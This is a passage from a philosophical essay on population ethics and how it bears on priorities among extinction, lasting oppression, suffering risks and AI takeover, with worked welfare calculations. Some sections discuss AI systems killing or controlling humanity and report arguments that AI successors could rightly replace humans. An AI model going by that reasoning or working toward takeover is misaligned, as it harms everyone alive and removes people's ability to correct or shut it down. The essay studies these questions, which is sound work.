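Almost none of the oppressive regime's subjects could have been free, though the calculation treats them as if they could. A person develops from one particular egg and sperm, so anything that affects when people conceive also affects who is born. A regime that controlled work, travel and housing would change who met whom and when they had children, and the effects would spread with each generation.

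*Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* (Pummer 2024) describes a climate policy with the same structure. Cutting emissions would be slightly worse for everyone now alive but much better for the trillions of people who live two centuries from now or later. It would also change when people conceive, so nobody who would exist in two centuries under business as usual would exist under the policy. If people's lives under business as usual are still worth living, it is unclear whom business as usual harms.

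Someone born two centuries into an oppressive regime is in the same position. Without the regime, that person would never have existed, so if their life is worth living, imposing the regime has not made them worse off. Strict necessitarianism therefore ignores most victims of lasting oppression and gives nearly the same answers as presentism. The main exceptions are beings whose existence does not depend on us. If our descendants fought an alien civilisation or took its resources, the aliens alive at the time might have existed anyway, and if so, they would count.

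Narrow views compare only how the same individual fares in different outcomes. Wide views also compare different people across outcomes. As Thornley explains in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, most wide views match each person with himself or herself where possible, then pair up as many of the remaining people as they can. Meacham developed a view of this kind in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* to solve the non-identity problem. If we must create either a healthy person with welfare 100 or a different, unhealthy person with welfare 1, a narrow view permits either choice, while a wide view requires us to create the healthy person.

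The example below uses invented numbers to apply these views to two regimes. A constitutional government asks the 8 billion people now alive to make some sacrifices. A ruling council that nobody can remove gives them slightly better lives to win their support. Nobody born later under one regime would exist under the other, and more people are born later under the council. The last three columns are in billions of units of welfare.

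| Regime | Each living person | Later people | Total view | Strict necessitarianism | Wide view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional government | +7 | 1,000 billion at +10 | 10,056 | 56 | 10,056 |
| Permanent council | +8 | 1,500 billion at +2 | 3,064 | 64 | 2,064 |

Strict necessitarianism favours the council, because the living are the only people who exist either way. The wide view pairs the 1,000 billion later people under the constitution with 1,000 billion of those under the council, who are each worse off by 8. The other 500 billion later people under the council have no counterparts, so their good lives add nothing. The constitution is better by 7,992 on the wide view and by 6,992 on the total view.

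On a wide view, the smaller of the two populations limits how much oppression can count. If only one billion later people would live under the constitution, there would be only one billion pairs to compare. The constitution and the council would then tie at 66 on the wide view, although the council would score almost 3,000 higher on the total view.

### Can a narrow view condemn oppression?

On narrow views, much of what an oppressive regime does is wrong, because imprisoning or censoring someone who has already been born makes that person worse off. But someone who holds a narrow view has trouble explaining what was wrong with the original decision to make the regime permanent, which is the decision that people working on AI risk hope to prevent.

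Some philosophers accept this result. David Boonin argues that we may create a person whose life is barely worth living instead of someone whose life would be much better. Risberg, in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, replies that Boonin's argument would also permit creating a person whose life is not worth living instead of someone with a good life. If Risberg is right, a similar defence of mild oppression would extend to regimes that make their subjects' lives not worth living.

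Pummer tries to keep a mostly narrow view by looking at what a life contains as well as its overall value. The suffering in a possible life can make it wrong to create that life, while the happiness in it can make creating it permissible but never required. Suppose Amy and Bobby would each have 60 years of happiness, but Amy would also have 6 months of suffering and Bobby none. We may create Amy if the only alternative is to create nobody. If we could create Bobby instead, creating Amy is wrong, because her life contains suffering and no more happiness than his.

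This distinction matters for oppression. In the example of two regimes, a life at +2 under the council could contain 10 units of happiness and 8 of suffering, or 2 units of happiness and no suffering. Pummer's principles count heavily against the first life when the alternative is a life with 10 units of happiness and no suffering. They give no similar reason against the second, in which the regime makes life dull rather than painful. A person who thinks a dull, unfree future would be a terrible loss still needs a wide or impersonal view to support that judgment.

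### McMahan and Roberts on why extinction is bad

A person-affecting view might still give extinction a high priority if possible people have a stake in coming to exist. Jeff McMahan, who regards extinction as the worst of all practically possible outcomes, tries to explain its badness this way. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, finds a step missing from his explanation.

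McMahan starts with a case from Jonathan Glover in which a pill gives everyone now alive a better life but makes them infertile. In Roberts's version, welfare rises from +8 to +10 for existing people, and many future people who would have been at +10 never exist. If taking the pill makes things worse, it must be because of those missing people. McMahan concludes that possible people matter for their own sake, even if they never exist, and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it.

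Roberts accepts all of this but denies that it makes extinction bad, because a person can matter without all of their losses mattering. On what Roberts calls the loss distinction thesis, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The loss a child suffers when its parents neglect it counts, but a child who is never conceived may also miss out on something without that loss making the world worse.

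McMahan has two arguments against this distinction. One is that the misery of a possible child is a reason not to create it, so the happiness of a possible child should likewise be a reason to create it. Roberts answers that the cases differ in the relevant respect, because the miserable child exists in the world where it suffers its loss, while the happy child does not exist in the world where it misses out.

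In the other argument, we could populate a distant planet with very many people. Most would have good lives, but some would certainly have bad ones. As in Thomas's case of Adam and Eve, if the good lives have no weight, it seems that we must not create any of these people. Roberts replies that we may populate the planet because each possible person has a high chance of a good life, just as parents may take a gamble that will probably help their child greatly. However, Roberts still ranks the resulting world below one where the planet stays empty. Roberts's reply would therefore allow us to continue the human race, but it does not make extinction the worst outcome.

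McMahan also points out that if our reason to create a happy person is weak, our reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe, but if it is strong, people have a duty to have children much more often than most would accept. One response is that the reason is weak for each possible person but adds up over trillions of them. Roberts objects that proponents of such two-tier views rarely say how many lives would have to go uncreated to outweigh a loss to someone who exists. Roberts argues that creating twenty happy kittens would not make up for leaving one existing kitten to suffer, and that it is unclear why thirty or forty would.

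The kitten case is persuasive about mistreating an individual, but less so about extinction, where both the living and future generations would lose if we did nothing. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) also challenges the assumption that merely possible people cannot have a claim to exist. If they do, and their claims can be added together, then preventing extinction could regain most of the priority it has on the total view without appealing to impersonal value. This would require giving up the idea that creating happy people is neutral.

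### Thornley's non-identity dilemma

Thornley, posting as EJT (2024), in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, argues that narrow and wide views both break down when the choices become slightly more complicated. The case against narrow views has three options: create Amy with welfare 1, create Bobby with welfare 100, or create both with welfare 10. A narrow view permits either of the first two when they are the only options. Once the third is available, the view must accept at least one of these results:

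- We may still create Amy alone at 1, even though creating both people would be better for Amy, add another good life and be perfectly equal.
- We may create both at 10, even though Bobby could have had 100 and the only gain is a mediocre life for Amy.
- We may create only Bobby. Adding a third option that would itself be wrong to choose has then made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before.

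Wide views avoid this trilemma but have trouble with choices made in sequence. Suppose pulling one lever creates Amy with welfare 1, and pulling another prevents the creation of Bobby with welfare 100. Each pull is permissible separately, since we may create a happy person or decline to. But if the levers are tied together, pulling them means choosing Amy over Bobby, which wide views forbid. So wide views imply either that it matters morally whether the levers are tied, or that a past choice can make it wrong to decline to create Bobby now.

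Decisions about the long-term future could have this form. A government might found an oppressive settlement on one planet and, decades later, decline to found a free one on another. It would be odd if these choices were acceptable when made separately but wrong when made together.

A defender of wide views can reply that people who foresee both choices should treat them as a single plan, and that a plan that creates only the worse-off person is wrong. This reply handles the lever case fairly well. But it implies that a couple could have a duty to have a child because of what they chose many years earlier, which EJT finds implausible.

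In the comments on the post, Lukas Gloor replies differently, arguing that person-affecting views were never meant to say what is best for possible people. Someone can care mainly about people who exist or are sure to exist, and accept only minimal duties towards anyone else they might create, such as not having an unhappy child when they could easily have had a happier one. This is close to how most people think about having children, and it would forbid a generation from carelessly imposing a tyranny on its successors. Gloor's reply makes the view easier to defend, but it gives up much of the view's support for work on oppression, because minimal duties could hardly make preventing mild oppression a thousand times as important as preventing extinction.

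A separate argument, which EJT credits to Tomi Francis, challenges the claim that adding happy people never makes the world better. Suppose a hundred people exist at welfare 40. It would be better if they were at 41 and ten billion new people were also at 41. It would be better still to lower the hundred back to 40 and raise the ten billion to 100. But the last world differs from the first only in having ten billion more happy people, so adding them must make the world better.

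The usual reply is that the middle world is better than the first only when the last is unavailable, because leaving the new people at 41 points harms them if they could have had 100. EJT answers that this is harm only in a technical sense, like giving a stranger £10 when you could have given £11. Many people will agree about the £10, but a gap of 59 points for each of ten billion people is harder to dismiss.

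### Thornley's fission dilemma

Thornley also argues that person-affecting views lose their main attractions if people can divide. In Thornley's example, surgeons could split Anna's brain and put each half into a copy of Anna's body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both continue Anna's stream of consciousness. Anna's life has welfare 80 without the operation. With it, Anna has 70 before the split, and Lefty and Righty have 100 each afterwards. A person running as software might face a similar choice about being copied.

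If Lefty and Righty count as new people, their happiness gives us no reason to operate, and many person-affecting views would forbid the operation because Anna gets 70 instead of 80. Yet the operation seems good for Anna, who would be happy to survive as Lefty alone and loses nothing if Righty also exists.

Counting Lefty and Righty as half a new person each does not solve the problem. Suppose Anna has 10 before the split, and Lefty and Righty have 60 each afterwards. Giving each half weight makes the total 70, less than the 80 Anna would have without the split. But Anna would gain from a split that left Lefty with 90 and Righty with 10, and 60 each is better than that.

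The remaining option is to count Lefty and Righty fully, as continuations of Anna. The view then has the same problems as the total view. If everyone could split into enough people with lives barely worth living, the view would require them to give up wonderful lives to do so. If humans reproduced by splitting, it could also require the present generation to give up nearly all its welfare for a tiny chance of a long future.

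Defenders can say these sacrifices are less troubling because the people who make them also benefit, through those who continue their lives. Thornley finds this little comfort when the sacrifice is enormous and the chance of benefit is tiny. Defenders can also attribute the problem to adding up welfare or multiplying it by small probabilities, but someone with an impersonal view could drop those rules too.

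The argument is strongest against people who adopt a person-affecting view because they dislike the sacrifices that the total view demands. It is weaker against those who hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. They can justify counting Lefty and Righty fully because the split is good for Anna, whereas creating a stranger is good for nobody who would otherwise exist.

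### Reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on possible people

Even people who find these replies convincing may think person-affecting views give humanity's survival too little weight. Thornley describes a case in which everyone alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless one person puts up with a scratched finger. If welfare is all that matters, "hard" person-affecting views forbid the scratch, because they never allow harming existing people to create happy ones. "Soft" views allow it but don't require it. Most people would surely say the person should accept the scratch.

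Two philosophers offer reasons for this that do not rely on the welfare of possible people. Samuel Scheffler argues that people now alive have a large stake in posterity. Greaves, reviewing Scheffler's 2018 book *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, distinguishes four kinds of reason in it:

- **Interest:** much of what we do, from research to political reform, is worth more if people are around to benefit from it after we die.
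- **Love:** many people love humanity and would be distressed by its destruction.
- **Valuation:** we value things such as singing, friendship and jokes, and want them to continue.
- **Reciprocity:** later generations depend on us, and the value of our lives depends in turn on them.

Greaves doubts that these reasons add much. If reasons of interest are about our own satisfaction, it would be grotesque to give them much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects that reading, saying that future people matter to us for more than our own benefit. But then, Greaves argues, reasons of interest seem to depend on his other reasons or on the ordinary moral case for caring about the future. Reasons of love and valuation mostly describe that people care about the future, without explaining why they should.

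Scheffler's reasons still count for someone who gives no weight to the welfare of possible people, because they come from what living people value. They would easily justify the scratched finger, and considerably larger sacrifices too. But if these reasons matter only through their effect on the living, their strength is limited. Suppose extinction made people's past efforts so much less valuable that the loss to the living doubled. In the earlier example, that loss would rise from 80 billion to 160 billion units, still only a five-hundredth of the loss from mild oppression on a wide view. Scheffler's reasons also apply to oppression, since a regime could suppress much of the art, friendship and political progress that people hope will continue.

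In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) considers a different reason, that humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake) and trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. This could explain why the last few thousand survivors of a war matter so much, even to someone who does not care how many descendants they have. It would give refuges a higher priority than they have when only the interests of the living count. Unlike Scheffler's reasons of interest, this reason would apply even if nobody alive cared about posterity.

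On the simplest reading, Frick's idea favours preventing extinction over preventing oppression, because humanity survives under a tyrant. But if we value humanity for its capacity for free thought and cooperation, a permanent tyranny might also destroy much of that value.

The value of humanity also has no obvious equivalent in units of welfare. In the earlier illustration, extinction would outrank mild oppression on a wide view only if humanity's survival were worth about 80 trillion units in itself. That equals the welfare of eight trillion people with flourishing lives, roughly a thousand times the number of people now alive.

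## The asymmetry and suffering-focused views: preventing terrible lives first

The asymmetry is the view that we ought not to create bad lives but need not create good ones. It can reverse the usual priorities, because future bad lives count against humanity's survival while future good lives don't count in its favor.

On the strict asymmetry, even a very small share of bad lives can make extinction the better outcome. Suppose nearly all of the 10 trillion future lives in the earlier illustration flourish but a few have welfare -10. If more than one life in 1,250 is that bad, the suffering outweighs the 80 billion units that survival is worth to people now alive. With 10^16 future lives, the threshold is one in 1.25 million.

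This calculation treats every bad life as a loss that no number of good lives can offset. Thomas shows that a theory can include the asymmetry without treating bad lives this way.

### From minimising harm to a complete theory

Thomas begins with the harm-minimisation view, the best-known attempt to turn the asymmetry into a decision rule. On this view, we should choose the option with the least total harm to the people who exist under it. A person's harm is how much worse off they are than under the available option that is best for them, with non-existence counting as zero welfare.

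The rule works in simple cases. Creating Eve with welfare -1 harms her by 1, so we should not create her. If her welfare would be +1, neither creating her nor leaving her uncreated harms anyone, so either choice is permissible.

The rule of minimising expected harm fails under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides how Eve's life will go if she is created. Her welfare will be 100 if the coin lands heads or tails, and -1 if it lands on its edge. The tiny chance of an edge landing means that creating Eve carries some expected harm, while not creating her carries none, so the rule forbids creating her. Any child might have a bad life, so the same rule would forbid having children at all.

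The rule can also go wrong when nothing is uncertain. In a case that Thomas takes from Jacob Ross, there are three options: Adam lives alone with a welfare of 10, Adam and Eve both live with 20, or Adam has -200 and Eve has 100. The rule prefers the second option to either of the others when only those two are available. But when all three are available, the second option involves 80 units of harm, because Eve could have had 100, while Adam living alone involves only 10, because he could have had 20. The rule therefore picks Adam living alone, although the second option is better for Adam and gives Eve a good life too.

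Thomas proposes to judge additional people by their prospects. On this view, called the expectational asymmetry, we ought not to create people whose lives would be bad in expectation, and we may, but don't have to, create people whose lives would be good in expectation. Creating Eve on the coin toss would then be permissible.

Suppose we could create Ann, Bea and Cat, knowing that two will have good lives and one a slightly bad life, but not whose life will be bad. Each faces a gamble like Eve's, with good expected welfare, but one bad life is certain, as in the earlier case of Eve, Cain and Abel. Thomas argues that if the gamble is acceptable for each person, creating the group is acceptable too. Surprisingly, we may therefore create a group whose lives are good on average, even if some members will certainly have bad lives.

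The step from individuals to groups assumes that only the number of people in each position matters, not who they are. Anyone who thinks that someone certain to suffer has a stronger complaint than someone who only might will object to this step. Thomas replies that the difference can depend only on how we refer to people. The same person is certain to suffer when we call them "the one who will suffer", but only might suffer when we call them "Ann".

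A complete theory also has to deal with cycles. Suppose that in the first option, Adam exists alone with a welfare of 100. In the second, Adam, Eve and Cain all have 105. In the third, Adam has 95 and the other two have 125 each. The second seems better than the first, because Adam gains and the added lives are good. The third seems better than the second, because the same people have more welfare in total. Yet we may choose the first over the third, because the third is worse for Adam and we have no duty to create Eve and Cain.

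Thomas borrows a solution from voting theory, where majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. The method compares the strength of the reasons along each chain of preferences. An option is impermissible if the reasons for moving from it to some rival are stronger than the reasons for moving back. On views that never allow a loss to existing people for the sake of adding happy people, the method rules out the second option and leaves the other two.

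### Four versions and what they imply for extinction

Thomas develops four versions of the theory, which combine the distinctions between narrow and wide views and between hard and soft views. On the narrow versions, the strength of the reason for choosing one option over another depends on three differences between them. N is the difference in welfare for people who exist either way, B is the difference due to additional bad lives, and G is the difference due to additional good lives:

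- Soft version: (N + B), offset by G
- Hard version: N + (B, offset by G)

"Offset" means that G can shrink a number of the opposite sign, at most to zero, and has no effect on a number of the same sign. Good lives can therefore justify creating bad ones but never make it obligatory. On the soft version, they can also justify a loss to people who exist either way.

Suppose one in 500 of the 10 trillion future lives has welfare -10 and the rest have +10. Compared with extinction, survival then gives 80 billion units of welfare to people already alive (N), -200 billion to future people with bad lives (B) and 99,800 billion to future people with good lives (G). Under the strict asymmetry, G doesn't count, so extinction is better by 120 billion. On the narrow soft version, the good lives reduce that 120 billion to zero, so survival and extinction are both permissible. On the narrow hard version,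 the good lives cancel out the bad ones and leave N, so we ought to choose survival.

The wide versions also favour survival by 80. They use the average welfare of the additional people, which is high here, so the bad lives don't count separately against survival.

Thomas applies the four versions to a choice about the long-run future. The status quo will probably lead to a great future with 10^20 lives, but there are small, equal chances of extinction and of a drab future with just as many lives that are, on average, barely worth living. We can do nothing, or we can replace either the chance of extinction or the chance of the drab future with a chance of the great one. The two improvements burden people now alive equally and have the same expected total welfare. On the total view, either improvement is permissible and doing nothing is wrong.

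| Version | Do nothing or prevent extinction? | All three options available |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | Either | Prevent extinction or improve the drab future |
| Narrow, hard | Do nothing | Improve the drab future |
| Wide, hard | Do nothing | Improve the drab future |
| Wide, soft | Either | Prevent extinction or improve the drab future |

None of the four versions requires us to prevent extinction, but all of them forbid doing nothing when we could improve the drab future. Even someone who denies any duty to create good lives may therefore have to make sacrifices for the distant future. Thomas found this especially surprising for the narrow soft version, which is the most permissive.

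The result assumes that the drab future contains some bad lives and that their expected suffering exceeds the loss to people alive now. If every life in it were dull but slightly good, the narrow versions would no longer require us to improve it, and the narrow hard version would forbid any sacrifice to improve it. The wide versions would still count against it. Mild oppression is a drab future, so its priority depends on whether some people living under it have lives worse than nothing or on whether we accept a wide view.

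Thomas also assumes that preventing extinction leaves people now alive worse off overall. But an AI that killed everyone would deprive them of the rest of their lives, so cheap safety work could easily leave them better off. All four versions would then require that work if the only alternative were doing nothing, although the narrow soft version would stop requiring it if the great future contained enough bad lives to outweigh the benefit to people now alive.

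### Whether the asymmetry makes extinction welcome

The philosopher Nils Holtug imagines the last inhabitants of Earth deciding whether to have children. Among their billions of descendants, a few would surely be miserable. If that misery counts and the happiness of the rest does not, it seems humanity should die out.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, finds that this argument tacitly assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. Anyone who thinks that adding good lives is neutral has an independent reason to reject this assumption, even though it sounds obvious.

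Suppose Afryea could live alone with welfare 5. Adding Beom-seok with welfare 1 would be neutral, so the world would be no worse. It would be better if both had 4, since welfare would then be equal and higher in total. So the world where both have 4 is no worse than the one where Afryea lives alone with 5. Yet the only differences between those two worlds are a loss to Afryea, which is bad, and the addition of Beom-seok, which is neutral but has offset the loss. Broome, who discovered this effect, calls such neutrality "greedy".

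The same reasoning applies to bad lives. Suppose Afryea again exists alone at welfare level 5, and we add Beom-seok and Csaba at 1 each. Lowering Beom-seok to -1 and raising Csaba to 5 then seems an improvement, because Csaba gains more than Beom-seok loses. The final world is no worse than the first, even though it contains a bad life and the first did not. Likewise, a future with a few miserable people among many happy ones need not be worse than extinction.

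However, greedy neutrality can also absorb good things. Suppose Afryea would have a welfare of 5 if she lived alone, but 6 if Beom-seok also existed with a welfare of 1. A world where both have 5 would be better than this second world, but no better than Afryea living alone, because it only adds a good life. The second world is therefore no better than Afryea living alone either, even though Afryea gains and nobody loses. In the same way, adding future people could absorb the interests of the living or the value of humanity itself, so that survival would be neither better nor worse than extinction.

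This result is awkward for anyone who hoped to combine the asymmetry with other reasons to prevent extinction. Thomas's hard versions avoid it because they require us to give Afryea the extra unit in a straight choice between two options. They can require this because they rank choices instead of outcomes and allow those rankings to form cycles.

Mogensen uses a similar argument against the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that coming into existence is a harm if the life contains any suffering. Benatar concedes that a life of mild, unbroken pleasure would be no worse than never existing. Suppose such a life has welfare 1 in each of two periods. A life with welfare 5 in the first period and -1 in the second is surely better, so it cannot be worse than never existing, even though it contains suffering.

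### How much happiness can outweigh suffering

Negative utilitarianism, the most extreme suffering-focused view, ranks outcomes only by the total amount of suffering in them. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that it implies that it would be good to use a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Mogensen points out that this argument leaves out animals. Human extinction would reduce total suffering only if animals didn't suffer more as a result. With this correction, the view clearly implies that ending all sentient life would be good, which is hardly less troubling.

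Few philosophers now defend negative utilitarianism, but many people share the thought behind it. *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, describes several milder related views. On one of them, a person's pleasure can make up for their own pain but not for somebody else's. Epicurean and some Buddhist views hold that happiness is valuable mainly because it is free of anything bad.

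In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows that a strong suffering-focused conclusion follows from premises many people would accept. One premise is that some number of lives of unrelieved agony, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. Another is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of happy ones. The argument also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings never form cycles, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

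The first part of the argument shows that one life of agony is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If it were no worse than, say, a thousand of them, then ten billion lives of agony would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. In the second part, for any number of blissful lives, enough slightly bad lives would outweigh them. Since one life of agony is worse than all of those slightly bad lives, it outweighs any amount of bliss.

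Some philosophers find this conclusion plausible anyway, and cite stories such as Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Mogensen suspects that readers are reacting to the wrong done to the child. If the child lived in a distant country, and the city had not caused the suffering but could end it only by giving up all its own happiness, Mogensen no longer finds it obvious that the city should end it.

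If the conclusion is true, extinction seems desirable, because at least one future person will almost certainly live in agony. Mogensen sees two ways to soften this. First, the threshold for agony could be so extreme that we cannot be confident anyone will reach it. Second, we cannot decide what to do from a ranking of outcomes alone, so we might still have other reasons to preserve humanity.

Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion and looks for the best premise to reject. Giving up the assumption that we can rank any two populations achieves little, because it still leaves the weaker result that ten billion lives of agony, rather than one, outweigh any amount of happiness. One estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10^28, of whom ten billion would be only one in 10^18.

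A more promising option is to accept, as the total view does, that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Another is to deny that enough slightly bad lives can always outweigh good ones. Some theories divide welfare into a higher part, such as autonomy and meaning, and a lower part, such as more trivial pleasures and pains. The best human lives could then outweigh any number of lives that are only slightly bad.

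The second option also affects how we judge the world today. US farms produced almost 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007. If these chickens' lives are slightly bad, together they might outweigh a great deal of human happiness, unless some human lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. But it is disputed whether the chickens' lives are only slightly bad, and this reply doesn't apply if they are terrible.

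### Which AI work these views favour

A view is downside-focused if, given what the future is likely to hold, it recommends preventing bad outcomes over securing good ones. Suffering-focused views usually qualify, as do many versions of the asymmetry and theories that give strong priority to the worst off. Whether a theory qualifies depends partly on how much more weight it gives to suffering than to happiness. A theory that counts the worst suffering a thousand times as much as the greatest happiness will almost always be downside-focused, but one that counts it twice as much may not be, depending on how good the future is likely to be.

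On these views, the long-term future matters because suffering could become far more common than it is now. Suppose an Earthbound future contains one unit of suffering and has a 10% chance of occurring, while a spacefaring dystopia contains a million units. Turning the Earthbound future into a paradise would prevent 0.1 units in expectation, while lowering the chance of the dystopia by one percentage point would prevent 10,000. Preventing s-risks therefore comes well ahead of trying to create a utopia.

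Work against pandemics and nuclear war is much less attractive on a suffering-focused view. It makes humanity more likely to settle space, where the greatest suffering could occur, but it also protects the stability that might help people avoid such suffering. Suppose humanity would have a 90% chance of eventually recovering from a global catastrophe, and that civilisation on its present course has a 5% chance of causing an s-risk. Preventing the catastrophe then lowers the overall chance of an s-risk only if a rebuilt civilisation would have more than about a 5.6% chance of causing one. Nobody can estimate these figures that precisely, so the work could be slightly good or slightly bad.

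AI is different because a system that killed humanity could itself settle space. It might use suffering minds as workers, run detailed simulations of evolution, or fight and threaten other AI systems. Alignment could prevent much of this, since an AI that cared about suffering would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid it.

But alignment work can also turn complete failures into near misses, which may be worse. An AI told to create as many happy minds as possible could fill space with miserable ones if its designers had misunderstood happiness. An AI that obeyed cruel owners would carry out their cruelty. A rival system could threaten to torture people to extract concessions from an AI that cared about them, but the threat wouldn't work on an AI that cared only about paperclips.

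As a rough illustration, suppose the chance of an s-risk is 5% if AI is completely misaligned, 1% if it is well aligned and 10% after a near miss. Alignment work that prevents some cases of complete misalignment then reduces the risk if fewer than 44% of those cases become near misses and the rest become well aligned. If the chance after a near miss is 50%, the limit falls to 8%. A project that is excellent on the total view could therefore be harmful on a suffering-focused view.

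Suffering-focused views therefore favour some kinds of safety work over others. Systems that people can correct or switch off give them time to notice a flaw before it spreads. Research on bargaining could prevent AI systems from carrying out threats. Developers could also avoid giving early systems a full description of human values, since a small error in it might be disastrous. International agreements that slow a race between developers would help with all of this work.

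By contrast, methods that only make an AI obey its owner, or keep humans alive under its control, raise the odds of survival without making suffering less likely. Most safety work probably falls somewhere in between. For example, a technique for detecting deception could protect against both extinction and a malicious system that would keep people alive.

### How much difference population ethics makes

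In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord argues that disagreements about population ethics make little practical difference to work on existential risk. Some theories give no weight to merely possible people, but Ord says that on all except the most implausible of these, it is still important to save future generations from disasters other than extinction, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Most things that threaten extinction also threaten such a collapse, so people with different theories can support the same work.

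In *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, Aird agrees that existential risk should be a priority but thinks this argument is overstated. The stakes are much smaller for someone who cares only about the quality of life of those who live through the collapse, not about losing all the people who might have settled space. Such a person might reasonably prefer to work on animal welfare or global health, where results are easier to predict.

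The asymmetry weakens Ord's argument further. Aird guesses that most lives after a collapse would be roughly neutral or somewhat good. If so, many versions of the asymmetry give little reason to prevent a collapse and more reason to prevent dystopias and s-risks. Aird also thinks a collapse would probably end within a few thousand years, with humanity either recovering or dying out.

Using the earlier illustration, suppose a collapsed world has 100 million people per century for 5,000 years, or 5 billion people, each with welfare 2 instead of 10. On a wide view, that is a loss of 40 billion units, half of what people now alive would lose through extinction. On the strict asymmetry, it is no loss, because the lives are still good. If humanity then died out, the total view would count the loss of a flourishing future at about 100 trillion units.

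Ord's argument also applies poorly to AI. A pandemic could kill most people and leave the survivors struggling, but an AI that took over would be more likely to leave nobody alive or keep people under its control. People with different theories can still agree on preventing such a takeover, provided their efforts also make oppression and suffering less likely.

### The objection that these views favour extinction

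Many people think a theory must be wrong if it implies that human extinction might be good. Mogensen's argument about greedy neutrality protects some versions of the asymmetry from this objection, and Thomas's theory protects others. Neither protects the strict asymmetry or views on which no happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so people who hold those views need another reply.

One reply appeals to people now alive, who have plans and relationships and most of whom want to go on living. The suffering-focused writer Magnus Vinding argues in *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* that a theory can aim only to minimise what is bad for people without implying that an early death is always best for the person who dies. Such a theory could, for instance, count being cut off from one's projects as a harm in itself.

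This reply works well when future suffering is modest. But if the interests of the living are simply added to the sum, they are worth 80 billion units in the illustration, and trillions of bad lives would outweigh them. The reply is stronger if people have a right not to be killed, since no amount of future suffering would then make it permissible to kill them. However, such a right only limits what we may do, so it doesn't determine how much money a charity should spend on preventing an accidental extinction.

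The philosopher Simon Knutsson, who argues that an empty world could be better, draws a similar line. He rejects violence but thinks it acceptable to argue that people should stop having children, or that humanity should not spend resources to ensure its own survival. Rejecting violence rules out the most frightening implication, but people who care about humanity's future will still find it hard to accept the remaining practical disagreement over whether preventing extinction deserves any support.

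Another reply is that it matters how humanity dies out. In a December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, which Qureshi and Wiblin wrote up, Mogensen noted that people who doubt that extinction would be bad are mostly worried about what humans do to animals. A misaligned AI would probably destroy much of the biosphere too, so they have little reason to welcome extinction by AI. Humanity might also come to treat animals better, as it once turned against slavery. Overall, Mogensen thinks extinction would still be very bad, though the arguments for doubting this should make us somewhat less sure. The point about the biosphere won't persuade someone who thinks most wild animals have lives worse than nothing. That person has more reason to worry that the AI would go on to create suffering itself.

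Cooperation is a more general reason not to work against human survival. Most people want humanity to survive, and those who care most about suffering are a small minority. If they worked against survival, they would lose allies and provoke opposition to everything else they do. By supporting it, or at least not opposing it, they can ask others to choose safety methods that also guard against the worst futures. Both sides benefit, because everyone wants to avoid those futures and such methods often require few extra resources.

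Moral uncertainty supports the same conclusion for anyone who gives some credence to theories on which survival is very valuable. A common version of this argument, that we should keep humanity alive now and let wiser descendants decide whether the future is worth having, is weaker than it sounds. Careful and compassionate descendants would avoid most s-risks anyway, and the futures with the most suffering are those in which such people never gain control. Leaving the decision open is therefore most useful when we also make it more likely that humane people will get to make it.

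## First point of dispute: whether AI successors could replace the human future

If AI systems killed everyone, they could carry on running factories, doing research and settling other stars, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind. On the total view, most of the loss from extinction is the good lives that never happen. The loss from an AI takeover therefore depends on whether the AI systems would have welfare, how good their lives would be, and what they would do with the future.

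Most work on AI risk sets this question aside. MacAskill says the prevailing approach treats misaligned takeover, like extinction, as a future of roughly zero value. A few people take the opposite position. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller argues that if we could create artificial beings with better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction so that they could use the planet's resources. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes support for AI successors as gradually growing.

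### How the loss depends on the value of an AI-run future

In the earlier illustration, eight billion living people and ten trillion future people all flourish if humanity keeps control. Suppose instead that AI systems kill everyone and run the future themselves. Let q be the value of that AI-run future as a fraction of the value that future people would have had. If q is 0, the AI systems feel nothing and create nothing of value. If q is 1, their civilisation is as good as ours would have been, and if q is negative, it contains more suffering than happiness. In billions of units of welfare, the loss on the total view is

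80 + (1 − q) × 100,000

| Value of q | Loss on the total view | Gain from cutting takeover risk by one percentage point, total view | Loss on presentism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,080 | 1,001 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 50,080 | 501 | 80 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.8 | 80 |
| -0.5 | 150,080 | 1,501 | 80 |

On the total view, an AI takeover is as bad as an asteroid when q is 0. When q is 1, the asteroid is about 1,250 times worse, and preventing a takeover gets no more weight than it does under presentism. If q is above 1.0008, the total view favours the takeover even though it kills everyone alive, which is close to Shiller's conclusion. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the total view, or at least to add a right not to be killed.

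The value of q also affects how takeover ranks against oppression. Mild oppression by human rulers was a loss of 80,064 on the total view, so an AI takeover is worse only if q is below about 0.2. On the strict asymmetry, happy successors would not offset any of the loss from a takeover, but miserable ones would add to it.

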